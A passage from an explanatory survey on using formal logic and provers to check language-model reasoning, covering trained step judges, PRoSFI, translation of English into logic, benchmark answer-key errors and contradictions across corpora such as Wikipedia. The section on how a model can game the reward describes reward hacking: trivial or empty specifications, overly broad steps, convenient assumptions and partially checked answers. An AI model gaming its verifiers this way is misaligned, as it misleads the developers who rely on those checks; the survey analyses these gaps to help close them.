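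The models became much better at finding wrong steps, but this usually improved the final answers by only a point or two. A better judge can help only when the seven solutions include both right and wrong ones.

The last three rows cover tasks unlike those in training. Llama improved clearly on two of them, while Qwen's changes were too small to rule out chance. In one scheduling problem, the task was to work out when Sarah could have gone to an art show, given that Lisa had seen her at the office from 11am to 2pm. One solution concluded that Sarah went during those same hours. The original Llama scored this step 0.94 out of 1, and the trained version scored it 0.06.

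Training on either kind of problem alone gave most of the benefit. Averaged over five tests, Llama scored 75.3 before training, 79.4 after training on logic alone, 80.4 after training on proofs alone and 80.8 after training on both. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000. The newer Qwen 3 4B gained less, from 86.5 to 87.2.

Formal labels can also make a judge too strict. When a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, the trained Llama lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.68, although the rounding was harmless.

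### Checking small claims instead of a whole proof

A process reward model can make mistakes about which steps are valid. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) kept a formal prover in the training loop. They first had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write Lean proofs alongside its reasoning, but few of the proofs worked. Those that did were often a single command that calls Lean's automation, so they showed little about whether the model's reasoning was valid.

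In PRoSFI, the model reasons in English and then lists its steps. Each entry names a logical rule, gives a conclusion as a formula, and identifies at most four earlier statements that the conclusion depends on. A prover checks whether each conclusion follows from the statements listed, so the model doesn't have to prove anything in Lean.

In one problem, the premises are that Hattie has moral courage, that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and that if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. The question is whether she does *not* gain community respect. The model lists two steps, first that Hattie stands up for her principles, and then that it is therefore false that she doesn't gain respect. The prover checks each step as a separate problem.

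An answer earns:

- 1.0 if it is correct and every step passes
- 0.3 if it is correct but some step fails
- 0.1 if it is wrong but in the right format
- 0 otherwise

Suppose four answers to the same question earn 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Under GRPO, their advantages are 1.68, −0.37, −0.37 and −0.95, so training discourages the two correct answers with unverified steps. If no answer passes verification in full and the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58, so the model can learn to get answers right before it learns to justify them.

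Chen and colleagues trained a model on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of artificial stories with known logical structure. They compared PRoSFI with rewarding only the final answer and with having the model write Lean proofs. The "Hard" test set has 64 problems, and the "Extra" set has 128 that are harder than any in training. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound. All figures are percentages.

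| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: correct and sound | Extra: correct | Extra: correct and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model answered 46% of the hard problems correctly. Training that rewarded only the final answer doubled this share, but most of the reasoning was still faulty. In one case, the model inferred that a man called Alvaro had overcome a challenge from two facts: he faced adversity, and he either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. The conclusion sounds reasonable but doesn't follow.

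PRoSFI produced similar results on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model was trained on puzzles with three to seven islanders. On puzzles with eight, it gave correct and sound answers 80.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% when training rewarded only the answer.

The improvement in soundness is large, but it may not all come from the prover. PRoSFI also makes the model break its reasoning into small, explicit steps. Chen and colleagues did not test this format with an answer-only reward, so we can't tell how much the format contributed. They checked the judge by hand on only 20 outputs and found it accurate but slightly too strict with PRoSFI.

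ProverQA also supplies a formal version of every premise and answer option, which removes the hardest part of the translation. The model has to write formulas only for its intermediate conclusions. To apply the method to Ana's handbook, someone would still have to decide whether the rule meant "if" or "if and only if".

### Does the skill carry over to ordinary reasoning?

Some people expect formal training to improve reasoning in general. Byron Cook, who founded the automated reasoning group at AWS, says in an El Español interview (*El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico*) that models trained on the output of proof assistants such as Lean become more logical, and even get better at designing recipes. He gives no figures.

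Work by Kamoi and colleagues offers some support. Training on Isabelle proofs alone raised Llama's score from 69.2% to 76.8% on a language inference test and from 90.4% to 96.0% on the scheduling problems. But this training taught the model to judge reasoning that another model had written, so the results don't show that it would reason better itself, let alone write better recipes.

Teaching a model to produce formal reasoning may transfer less well. Kamoi and colleagues cite Morishita and others, who found that training directly on formal logic brought limited benefits outside formal logic. Morishita's team got better results by converting the formal solutions into English and using a training method that reduces forgetting. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that their own approach avoids the problem because a judge always answers "correct" or "incorrect", whatever language the reasoning is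 in. This is plausible, but the two studies used different set-ups, so comparing them doesn't test the explanation.

Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test, giving their Llama models 500 questions from each of three sets they had not used in training.

| Test | Untrained | Reward for the answer only | LogicReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with conflicting rules | 50.1 | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| School mathematics | 79.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
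| Common sense | 50.5 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

The LogicReward model gained 13.6 points on common sense, but the model trained without any verifier gained 11.9, so the verifier accounts for at most 1.7 points of the gain. It accounts for at most 3.0 points on the conflicting rules and 0.6 on mathematics. With 500 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

There is good evidence that formally checked labels can train a better judge of informal reasoning, at least for some models. The evidence that these labels make a model reason better on unrelated tasks is much weaker. PRoSFI's tests were all logic puzzles, and Kim and Yun's main results concern formal proofs.

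Besides general transfer, another reason to train models in formal languages is that Lean lets them practise on a huge scale with feedback they can trust. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives this as part of its case for still pursuing formal proof, even though models are becoming good at rigorous proofs in ordinary language and do worse when they have to use Lean.

### How a model can game the reward

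Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, including outputs that exploit a gap between what the verifier checks and what the developers want.

A model can pass a verifier without solving the intended problem by proving something trivial. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a model had to write programs that met formal specifications. The specification for one packing problem required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number could pass. Other tasks accidentally included a finished solution that the model could call. The verifier was correct in these cases because the programs did meet the specifications.

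The problem gets worse if the model writes the specification too. It could require only that "true" be true, or that the program work whenever "false" is true. Every program satisfies these empty specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) gives them a reward of zero. Otherwise, an empty specification that passed could earn more than a useful one that failed, and the model might learn to write empty ones. *SpecRL* also gives zero to any attempt that adds an assumption or changes the original program.

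PRoSFI prevents the model from choosing an easier claim, because the last formula must match the correct answer option. The premises come from the dataset, so the model can't add a convenient one. But a single step can depend on four statements, and the prover may fill in several inferences between them and the conclusion. In Hattie's case, the model could cite all three premises and state the answer in one step. That step would pass, although it skips the reasoning that the reward is meant to encourage.

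LogicReward is more vulnerable to convenient assumptions. In one of its examples, the premise is that a man gives a speech at an ornate costume party, and the conclusion is that he is public speaking. The language model first assumed that someone who gives a speech is speaking, but Isabelle couldn't complete the proof. The revised assumption, that a man who gives a speech is public speaking, is harmless here, but it amounts to "if the premise is true, so is the conclusion". An assumption of this form would make any step pass, including "Ana works full-time, so she may take leave".

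The instructions call for valid assumptions, but no part of the score measures whether they are true. The premise score covers only the premises the step cites. Because it measures similarity, it may also fail to detect a small but important change, such as 8 months' service becoming 18. The main protection is that half the score depends on whether the final answer is correct, but this requires labelled answers.

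The revision process also favors translations that pass, because it keeps changing the assumptions until Isabelle accepts the proof. This can repair a clumsy translation, but it can also hide a bad inference. LogicReward limits the damage by scoring a fixed set of answers, so the model can't learn through repeated attempts what scores well, as it could in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues would like to use the reward in reinforcement learning once it is fast enough, where this weakness would matter more.

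The FoVer process reward models avoid this problem during labelling because the solutions are already formal, so there is no translation to choose. The risk comes later, because a process reward model is itself a neural network, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such models are opaque and open to gaming. Kamoi and colleagues used the FoVer models to choose between seven finished solutions. If developers used one as a reward over many rounds of training, the model being trained might learn to produce faulty steps that the reward model scores highly.

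A verifier can also leave part of an answer unchecked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates this problem in an experiment where a language model applies a series of replacements to a string and the verifier checks only the last pair of symbols in the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward as one with only the last pair right, so the reward alone can't teach the model to prefer the correct one. The experiment therefore adds audits that check the whole answer. PRoSFI has a similar gap, since the prover checks the list of formulas but not the English reasoning before it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is sound.

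Some rewards also discourage models from admitting that a question is open. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward given to a model for claiming that a statement is derivable, whether or not the claim is true and without requiring a proof. It also cites Gangwani and Bansal's finding that GRPO with a reward for the final answer made models slightly worse at recognising when the answer was "unknown". PRoSFI requires a derivation, but Chen and colleagues left out every problem whose answer was "uncertain". Their results therefore don't show whether the model would answer "uncertain" about Ana or try to build a proof either way.

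## Why is it hard to translate a sentence into logic?

A verifier can check only the formulas it receives, so its verdict on an English sentence depends on the translation. A translation is faithful if the formula is true exactly when the sentence is true in its intended sense. This is hard to test because a formula has no meaning on its own. "Cube(a) ∧ LeftOf(a, b)" seems to be about a cube to the left of something. If we rename the symbols to get "P(a) ∧ R(a, b)", a solver will treat the formula as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

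### Choosing a vocabulary

In their survey of translation into first-order logic, Brunello and colleagues argue that we can judge a formula only relative to an ontology, which consists of a list of symbols (the *signature*), their intended meanings (the *labelling*) and any background axioms (the *theory*).

A sentence doesn't determine its ontology. The survey gives three formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

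- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

All three are correct, but they differ in what a translator can express later. If the next sentence is "Anyone who passed the physics exam may use the laboratory", a translator who chose PassedSomeExam cannot translate it, because that vocabulary doesn't treat exams as separate objects. If the text later says that Ana got a B in physics, only the vocabulary with Grade can express it. PassedSomeExam is enough if the text never mentions exams again.

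These formulas translate the same sentence, but a solver treats Passed and PassedSomeExam as unrelated unless the theory connects them, for example with the axiom ∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))).

### Why reports of accuracy conflict

Choosing the vocabulary is called *ontology extraction*, and writing a formula in a given vocabulary is called *logical translation*. Most tests require a model to do both at once, so it is hard to tell which step caused an error.

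It has also led to conflicting results. The FOLIO team estimated that GPT-4 translated with 52% accuracy, or 62% when the prompt included worked examples. The MALLS team, which introduced a collection of 28,000 sentences with formulas, scored the same model at about 80%. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, trace the disagreement to the scoring. Because GPT-4 used its own symbols, neither team could simply test whether its formula was equivalent to the reference answer. The FOLIO team checked whether the translated premises led to the right verdict on a conclusion, while the MALLS team measured how much each formula overlapped with the reference.

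These scoring methods can give the same translator very different results. A FOLIO story has about six premises and a conclusion. If a translator gets each sentence right 90% of the time, independently, it will get all seven right only 48% of the time. A score that averages over sentences and gives partial credit would be 90% or more.

In their own test, Brunello and colleagues supplied the vocabulary so a solver could check for equivalence. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, gave a formula equivalent to the reference for 94% of 159 logic exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. GPT-4o-mini scored 84% and 73%.

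FOLIO is public, so the models might have memorised some of the answers. To test this, the researchers generated new formulas by making one small change to the correct one, such as replacing "for all" with "there exists". Given up to nine candidates, o3-mini picked the correct formula for 95% of the FOLIO sentences. In a harder test, it had to rank seven formulas, with the correct one and an equivalent version at the top and two forms of its negation at the bottom. It succeeded 82% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 44%. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain o3-mini's results.

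Nobody has a comparable test of ontology extraction. According to the survey, researchers judge a vocabulary only indirectly, by whether the formulas written in it are correct.

### What ordinary language adds

Formal languages can usually express less than ordinary language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that a translation preserve the parts of the meaning that matter for the task. It also recommends choosing a formal language that can represent those parts and still lets a program reason with an acceptable amount of computation.

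Some difficulties don't require anything beyond first-order logic. One is the scope of quantifiers, which is ambiguous in "Every student passed some exam". If there was a single exam they all passed, the formula has to begin with "there exists" instead of "for all":

∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

Small words can be ambiguous too. "Either tea or coffee" may or may not allow both, and "if" sometimes means "if and only if", as in the rule about Ana's leave. "A child has a mother" is about all children, but "a child has a fever" is probably about one.

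Translation is also hard because sentences rely on common knowledge they don't state. If Ana's only exam was on Monday, we know that she had none on Tuesday. A solver can't infer this unless someone adds that Monday and Tuesday are different days, because the formulas otherwise allow both names to refer to the same day.

A translation also has to keep track of time. "The door was locked, but Ana unlocked it" becomes a contradiction if the translator writes Locked(door) and ¬Locked(door). First-order logic can avoid this by treating times as objects, as in Locked(door, 1) and ¬Locked(door, 2), but then it needs axioms about what stays the same from one moment to the next. Temporal logics instead have operators such as "always" and "eventually". In linear temporal logic, the most common of these, a program can always decide whether formulas are consistent, but the worst cases are believed to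 be harder than in propositional logic.

Vague terms, exceptions, beliefs and probabilities fit first-order logic less well:

- "Ana is tall" has no exact cut-off. A translator can invent one, such as 180 cm, but then someone a millimetre shorter isn't tall. Fuzzy logic lets statements be partly true. In a common version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, and "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A. If "Ana is tall" is 0.5 true, so is "Ana is tall and Ana is not tall". This is awkward for a program meant to detect contradictions.
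- "Birds fly" has exceptions. If we translate it as ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), a penguin creates a contradiction. Default logics allow the conclusion that a bird flies unless something shows otherwise. To apply such a rule, a solver has to establish that nothing contradicts the conclusion. In full first-order logic, no program can always do this.
- "Lois believes that Superman can fly" doesn't imply that she believes Clark Kent can fly, even though they are the same person. In first-order logic, swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether a formula is true. Logics of belief can block the swap, but the standard ones also assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and reasoning in them is generally more expensive.
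- "It will probably rain" isn't simply true or false about the weather. A probabilistic logic can give "it will rain" a probability of, say, 0.7. But the probabilities of separate statements don't determine how likely they are to be true together. In general, that requires a probability for every combination, and ten statements have 1,024 combinations.

A translator can often avoid a richer logic by leaving out detail, for example by recording "Lois believes that Superman can fly" as a single unanalysed statement. This works unless an argument depends on what she believes.

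### How researchers score a translation

A program can't directly check whether a formula matches what a writer meant, so Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish between having the same meaning and passing a computable test used as a substitute. The commonly used tests have different faults.

The simplest is to compare the formulas as strings of symbols. The BLEU score, which engineers designed for translation between human languages, measures how many short sequences two texts share. In an example from Brunello and colleagues, the sentence is "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference and the model's answer are:

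- ∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))
- ∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

The answer is reasonable, but its BLEU score is only 0.18 out of 1.

The MALLS team also used a truth-table score. It pairs the symbols in the two formulas, here matching InEU with CountryInEU, and lists every combination of true and false. Three properties give eight combinations, and the formulas have the same result in seven, so the score is 0.875. The results differ for something that is in the EU but is neither a country nor an EU country, such as Paris. The answer loses marks because of how the program paired the symbols.

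A more serious fault is that this score ignores quantifiers. Suppose a model changes "for all" to "there exists" in the reference:

∃x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

This formula is true if the world contains a single spoon, because a spoon isn't a country and so can't break the rule. The formula still gets a perfect score. In the FOLIO test, GPT-4o-mini's average truth-table score was 0.91, although only 73% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference.

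Testing for logical equivalence avoids both problems. A solver looks for a situation in which the model's formula and the reference formula differ in truth value, and the answer passes if there is none. The survey recommends this test if the model is given the vocabulary in advance. The test still relies on the reference being correct, and it rejects a defensible reading that differs from the reference.

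Researchers can also avoid reference formulas by checking whether a set of translations gives the right result on an inference task. This works with any vocabulary, but mistakes can cancel out. Take the argument "No albatross is a fish. Percy is an albatross. So Percy is not a fish." Suppose that a model leaves out "not" twice:

- ∀x (Albatross(x) → Fish(x))
- Albatross(percy)
- Fish(percy)

The first and last formulas are the opposite of what they should be, but the conclusion still follows, so the model gets full marks. Bad translations can also do well when the right answer is "unknown". If a model uses unrelated symbols in every sentence, the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so the solver always returns "unknown". Conversely, one bad formula in an otherwise correct set can make the answer wrong, and the model then scores no better than if it had mistranslated every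 sentence.

### Errors in the answer keys

The survey describes seven main collections of sentences paired with formulas:

| Collection | Pairs (approximate) | Source of the English | Source of the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 3,800 | People | People |
| Grade Grinder Corpus | 280 | Textbook exercises | Students, with automatic marking |
| MALLS | 28,000 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Willow | 16,000 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
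| PROOFFOL | 10,000 | ProofWriter | GPT-4o |
| ProverQA | 17,000 | A language model | A rule-based program |
| Text2log | 100,000 | Templates | A rule-based program |

Rule-based programs produce well-formed logic, but template sentences are much less varied than real text. PROOFFOL keeps a translation only if it leads to the right verdict, so it can keep translations whose mistakes cancel out.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. It found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. The FOLIO figure counts a whole story as wrong if any of its sentences had an incorrect formula. If each faulty item contained only one such sentence, about 82% of the individual sentences would be translated correctly. Of the 202 FOLIO conclusions checked, 17 had the wrong label. The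 check found no errors in 213 items from the Grade Grinder Corpus.

One common mistake is to reverse a rule. MALLS contains the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes both. Other mistakes came from the instructions given to the people who checked the MALLS formulas. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the instructions allowed a formula meaning only that at least one turtle does.

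A correct translation can be scored as wrong when the reference answer contains an error. FOLIO translates "Some musicians love music" as ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if anything in the world is not a musician. The correct formula has ∧ in place of →. When o3-mini gave that formula, its answer was scored as wrong.

The reviewers corrected the answers and tested three models again, supplying the vocabulary each time. The table shows the percentage of items for which each model's formula was equivalent to the reference.

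| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |

Some of the gain may come from better vocabularies, since the reviewers corrected those too. Gemma's scores rose to 82.7% and 93.9% when Brunello and colleagues left out ambiguous items, which made up 17.8% of FOLIO and 51% of MALLS. Deciding what counts as ambiguous takes judgement, and the two reviewers initially disagreed about it in 10% to 13% of cases.

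Gemma's 74.2% isn't comparable with o3-mini's 80%, because many of the FOLIO items here are whole stories. Neither study tested the largest models of 2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do. But both studies made the task easier by supplying the vocabulary.

### When the wording changes

A translator without a fixed vocabulary has to recognize when two expressions mean the same thing. If one sentence mentions "students" and the next "pupils", a model that writes Student(x) and then Pupil(x) has created two unrelated predicates for the same thing. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call this *symbol drift* in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*.

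Researchers took five sets of logic problems, including FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA, and replaced repeated expressions with synonyms, paraphrases or different sentence structures. People rated how well the new versions preserved the meaning and reasoning, and the average for each set was between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5. A language model then translated the problems into logic, and a solver worked out the answers.

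GPT-4's score on FOLIO fell from 73.8% to 44.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72.5% to 22.1%. Averaged over all the tests, GPT-4 dropped from 88% to 57%. In a preliminary experiment, replacing a name or noun with a pronoun or indirect description lowered GPT-4's accuracy the most, by about 27 points on average. Changes in sentence structure lowered it by about 11 points.

Telling the models, with examples, to use the same symbol for the same concept made no significant difference. Having the model keep a table of concepts and symbols as it translated helped much more. When the model meets a new expression, it adds a row, reuses an existing symbol or splits a concept into parts, for example by replacing PopularShow(x) with Popular(x) ∧ Show(x). The table raised GPT-4's score on the reworded FOLIO problems to 68.3% and its average over all the tests to 81%. Llama 3 8B often failed to follow the table's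 format, and its scores fell on some tests until Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful examples.

These tests are severe because the method deliberately picks different expressions for the same concept. The models date from early 2025 or before, and some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly. Still, the table recovered most of GPT-4's lost accuracy without changing the logic of the problems. This suggests that keeping vocabulary consistent is a large part of the difficulty, even for a model that handles "and", "not" and "for all" well.

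### Repairing a translation

The most common repair method is to run a syntax checker and send its error messages back to the model. A program can also prevent syntax errors by limiting the model to symbols that keep the formula grammatical. Both methods are dependable, but they address only the easier mistakes. In the audit, 88 of the 117 faulty FOLIO items and 39 of the 42 faulty MALLS items were grammatical but had the wrong meaning.

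Back-translation can catch some of these errors. The survey describes a 2026 system by Amrollahi and others that translates a formula into natural language and back, then uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model diagnoses the mismatch so that the system can repair it. But an error can survive the round trip. Suppose a model misreads "only students may enter" as "all students may enter". If it then translates its formula into "every student may enter" and back into logic, the two formulas will match.

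A solver can also help a model choose between two candidate translations. In a method by Ryu and others, the solver first checks whether the two are equivalent. If they aren't, it produces a situation in which one is true and the other false. For "Every student passed some exam", the situation might be that Ana passed only physics and Ben passed only history. The model then decides whether the sentence is true in that situation, which may be easier than comparing two formulas. But the solver can't find a difference if both candidates contain the same mistake, and the model may still misjudge the example.

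Language models can also judge formulas directly. In the audit paper, Brunello and colleagues had models label each formula "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain" and suggest a replacement for any they didn't accept. Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas, and over 97% of the formulas it accepted were correct. It accepted about half of the formulas in each collection.

The judges were much less reliable at fixing the formulas they rejected. Averaged over three models and three collections, only 51% of the final formulas were right when the judge had labelled the original "incorrect", and 28% when the label was "uncertain". Asking the judges to be more suspicious didn't help, and Gemma did worse when the prompt told it to assume a formula was wrong until it had failed to find a flaw.

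The judges may therefore be more useful for choosing which items people should check first. In a simulation, a reviewer who started with the items Gemma doubted could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy by checking about 20% of the items, compared with 76% of the original collection in random order. For MALLS, checking 5% was enough. The simulation assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was less useful than Gemma for choosing items. Even in the set-ups that worked best overall, the reviewer had to check 40% to 50% of FOLIO. The researchers recommend testing a judge on a small sample before relying on it for a new collection or with a new model.

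## What stands in the way of translating a whole corpus?

A corpus is a large collection of texts, such as an encyclopedia, a country's laws or the research papers on a disease. If someone translated a whole corpus into logic, a verifier could check a chatbot's statements against all of it instead of one handbook. This takes more than translating single sentences correctly, because the translations also have to fit together, and the texts themselves may disagree.

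### One vocabulary for every document

The best vocabulary for a sentence depends on the text around it, as the exam example from Brunello and colleagues showed. A translator can read all of a short handbook before choosing symbols. In a corpus, a document that needs a finer vocabulary may turn up after thousands of others have been translated, and the translator then has to revise those translations.

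Documents can also use the same words differently. Suppose Ana's handbook counts months of service from the day she joined, while a payroll memo leaves out unpaid leave. The handbook's method gives her 8 months and the memo's gives her 7. If a translator uses one symbol for both counts, the solver will find a contradiction although the documents agree. If the translator uses two symbols, the solver will treat the counts as unrelated and accept a record in which Ana joined 8 months ago but has worked for 9. To prevent this, someone has to add an axiom that the memo's count can't exceed the handbook's.

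Even the translation of a single book can produce several definitions of the same concept. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 agents, which are copies of a language model that can edit files and run programs, to translate a mathematics textbook into Lean. Agents working on three different chapters each wrote their own definition of an "N-partition", a kind of list of whole numbers. The definitions were equivalent, but Lean could not apply results about one to the others. The agents wrote a fourth, shared definition and moved two of the chapters onto it. The third chapter had 8,000 lines of code built on its own definition, so they kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

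Another system, *M2F*, writes the definitions and statements first, then freezes the statements before it works on the proofs. Later work can then build on statements that won't change, but early mistakes do more damage.

### How small problems grow

If a translator gets 95% of sentences right and its errors are independent, it will get all of twenty premises right only 36% of the time. To get all twenty right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.7% accuracy on each sentence.

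Real errors are not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult documents, most conclusions will be more reliable than these figures suggest. But a mistake in a definition that many documents share can invalidate every conclusion that uses it.

A translator with 95% accuracy would produce 50,000 wrong formulas from a corpus of a million statements, and some of these would contradict correct ones. When a solver reports a conflict, someone therefore has to check whether the texts contradict each other or the translation is wrong.

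Finding the conflicts is also a problem. A million statements form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a program that tested a thousand pairs a second would need 16 years to test them all. It would still miss contradictions that only appear when three statements are combined, like the one about the magpie's wings. Testing all of the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three at the same rate would take about five million years.

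A solver can take all the formulas at once and look for a way to make them true together, so it doesn't have to try every set. But with so many formulas, the search may never end or may take far too long, as it did for Cyc's general theorem prover. A more realistic approach is to retrieve a few statements that seem related to a claim and test only those. This is much faster, but it misses any contradiction that involves a statement that wasn't retrieved.

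### Texts that contradict each other

Even a perfect translation of an inconsistent corpus would be inconsistent. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measures how common contradictions are in the English Wikipedia. Its system, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search Wikipedia for passages that might conflict with a given fact and work out whether they do. The model also looks up unfamiliar terms and checks whether two passages are about the same person or thing.

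Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the 700, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate could be higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. They estimate that Wikipedia contains between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradicted facts, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion facts.

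One contradiction concerns the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier. According to one article, he received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year he was born.

In a larger collection of 331 inconsistent facts, 54.7% of the conflicts were about numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by only one, often because of a date. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions. The rest included differing definitions, conflicts over time or place, and confusion between things with similar names. A better vocabulary might remove some of these conflicts, but it can't correct a wrong date.

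Programs can't yet find these contradictions reliably by themselves. CLAIRE scored 75.1 at separating inconsistent facts from consistent ones, on a test where guessing scores 50 and a perfect result is 100. It was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools. Ruling out a contradiction is also much harder than confirming one. People read an average of 21 passages, a tiny part of Wikipedia, before labelling a fact consistent.

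Contradictions within Wikipedia matter to anyone who uses it to check a chatbot. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing fact-checking programs, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something else in Wikipedia. The verdict on such a claim depends on which article the program retrieves.

In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so one contradiction is enough to make a solver's proofs unreliable. If a solver had all of Wikipedia as premises, along with the rule that a title has only one date of creation, the two dates for François's title would let it prove any false statement.

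### Reasoning in spite of contradictions

Cyc deals with this by dividing its knowledge into *microtheories*, which are sets of assertions that share a context, such as a subject, a period of history or a work of fiction. Each microtheory should be consistent, but different microtheories can contradict each other. One can contain the assertion that there are no vampires, while another, for the novel *Dracula*, contains one that Dracula is a vampire. Microtheories can also inherit assertions from more general ones, so nobody has to repeat general facts, such as that people have heads, in every context.

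Cyc reasons within a chosen context, or microtheory, so a contradiction elsewhere doesn't affect the answer. But someone has to decide where each assertion belongs, and Cyc may fail to find a fact that was put in the wrong microtheory. Microtheories also separate contradictions without resolving them. If each Wikipedia article had its own microtheory, Cyc would not compare the two dates for François's title, and nobody would learn that one of them is wrong.

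Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984, and 2,000 person-years of work produced "tens of millions" of assertions. If that means thirty million, the rate was 15,000 per person-year. At that rate, translating Wikipedia's 2.4 billion facts by hand would take 160,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, because writing a general rule about the world is harder than recording a date, but it explains why researchers want language models to do the translation.

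A *paraconsistent logic* changes the rules of inference so that a contradiction doesn't entail everything. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine such a logic with a language model. For each basic statement, the system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The main possibilities are:

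| Can verify it? | Can refute it? | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model has evidence only for the statement |
| No | Yes | The model has evidence only against it |
| No | No | The model doesn't know |
| Yes | Yes | The model's information conflicts |

If the model gives an unusable answer to either question, that part of the value is undefined. In the paper's example, the model could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

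The logic calculates the values of longer statements from these answers. "Not A" swaps the two answers for A. If all the answers are usable, "A and B" is verified if both parts are verified, and refuted if either part is refuted. Suppose the model both verifies and refutes "an albatross is an organism". The contradiction "an albatross is an organism and is not an organism" then counts as verified. But if the model refutes "the moon is cheese" and doesn't verify it, the contradiction doesn't entail that statement.

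Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's proof system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. The system stores the model's first verdict on each statement and reuses it, so that a value can't change halfway through an argument. The proof works for any fixed set of values, so it doesn't depend on the model being right. If the first verdict is wrong, the system keeps using it.

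Some useful inferences are also invalid in this logic. From "the medicine is in stock or on order" and "the medicine is not in stock", we would normally conclude that it is on order. But if the pharmacy's records both verify and refute that it is in stock, both premises count as verified, even if there is no evidence of an order. This form of argument is therefore invalid, even when the records are consistent. The amount of computation may be another obstacle, because the system asks each question several times and takes the majority answer, which would be a lot of work for millions of statements. Allen and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions, which is very different from reasoning over a corpus.

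Another option is to give each statement a weight or a probability and look for the labels that fit best overall, as BeliefBank does with a model's answers. The weights are hard to choose. If four articles take a wrong date from the same website and a fifth has the right one, equal weights will favour the wrong date. Better weights would have to reflect each article's sources, which the text may omit. Finding the best set of labels is also at least as hard as testing for consistency.

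The simplest remedy is to formalize less. For example, a company can formalize only its leave policy and put one person in charge of it, who can correct contradictions in the policy itself. But the verifier can't report anything useful about questions the policy doesn't cover. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a similar choice in a mathematics library. The library's developers limited it to one research field and worked slowly enough for people to understand and trust the result. They warn that this strategy "does not immediately scale", because they can reliably teach their standards to only a small group of mathematicians.

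### What mathematicians have translated

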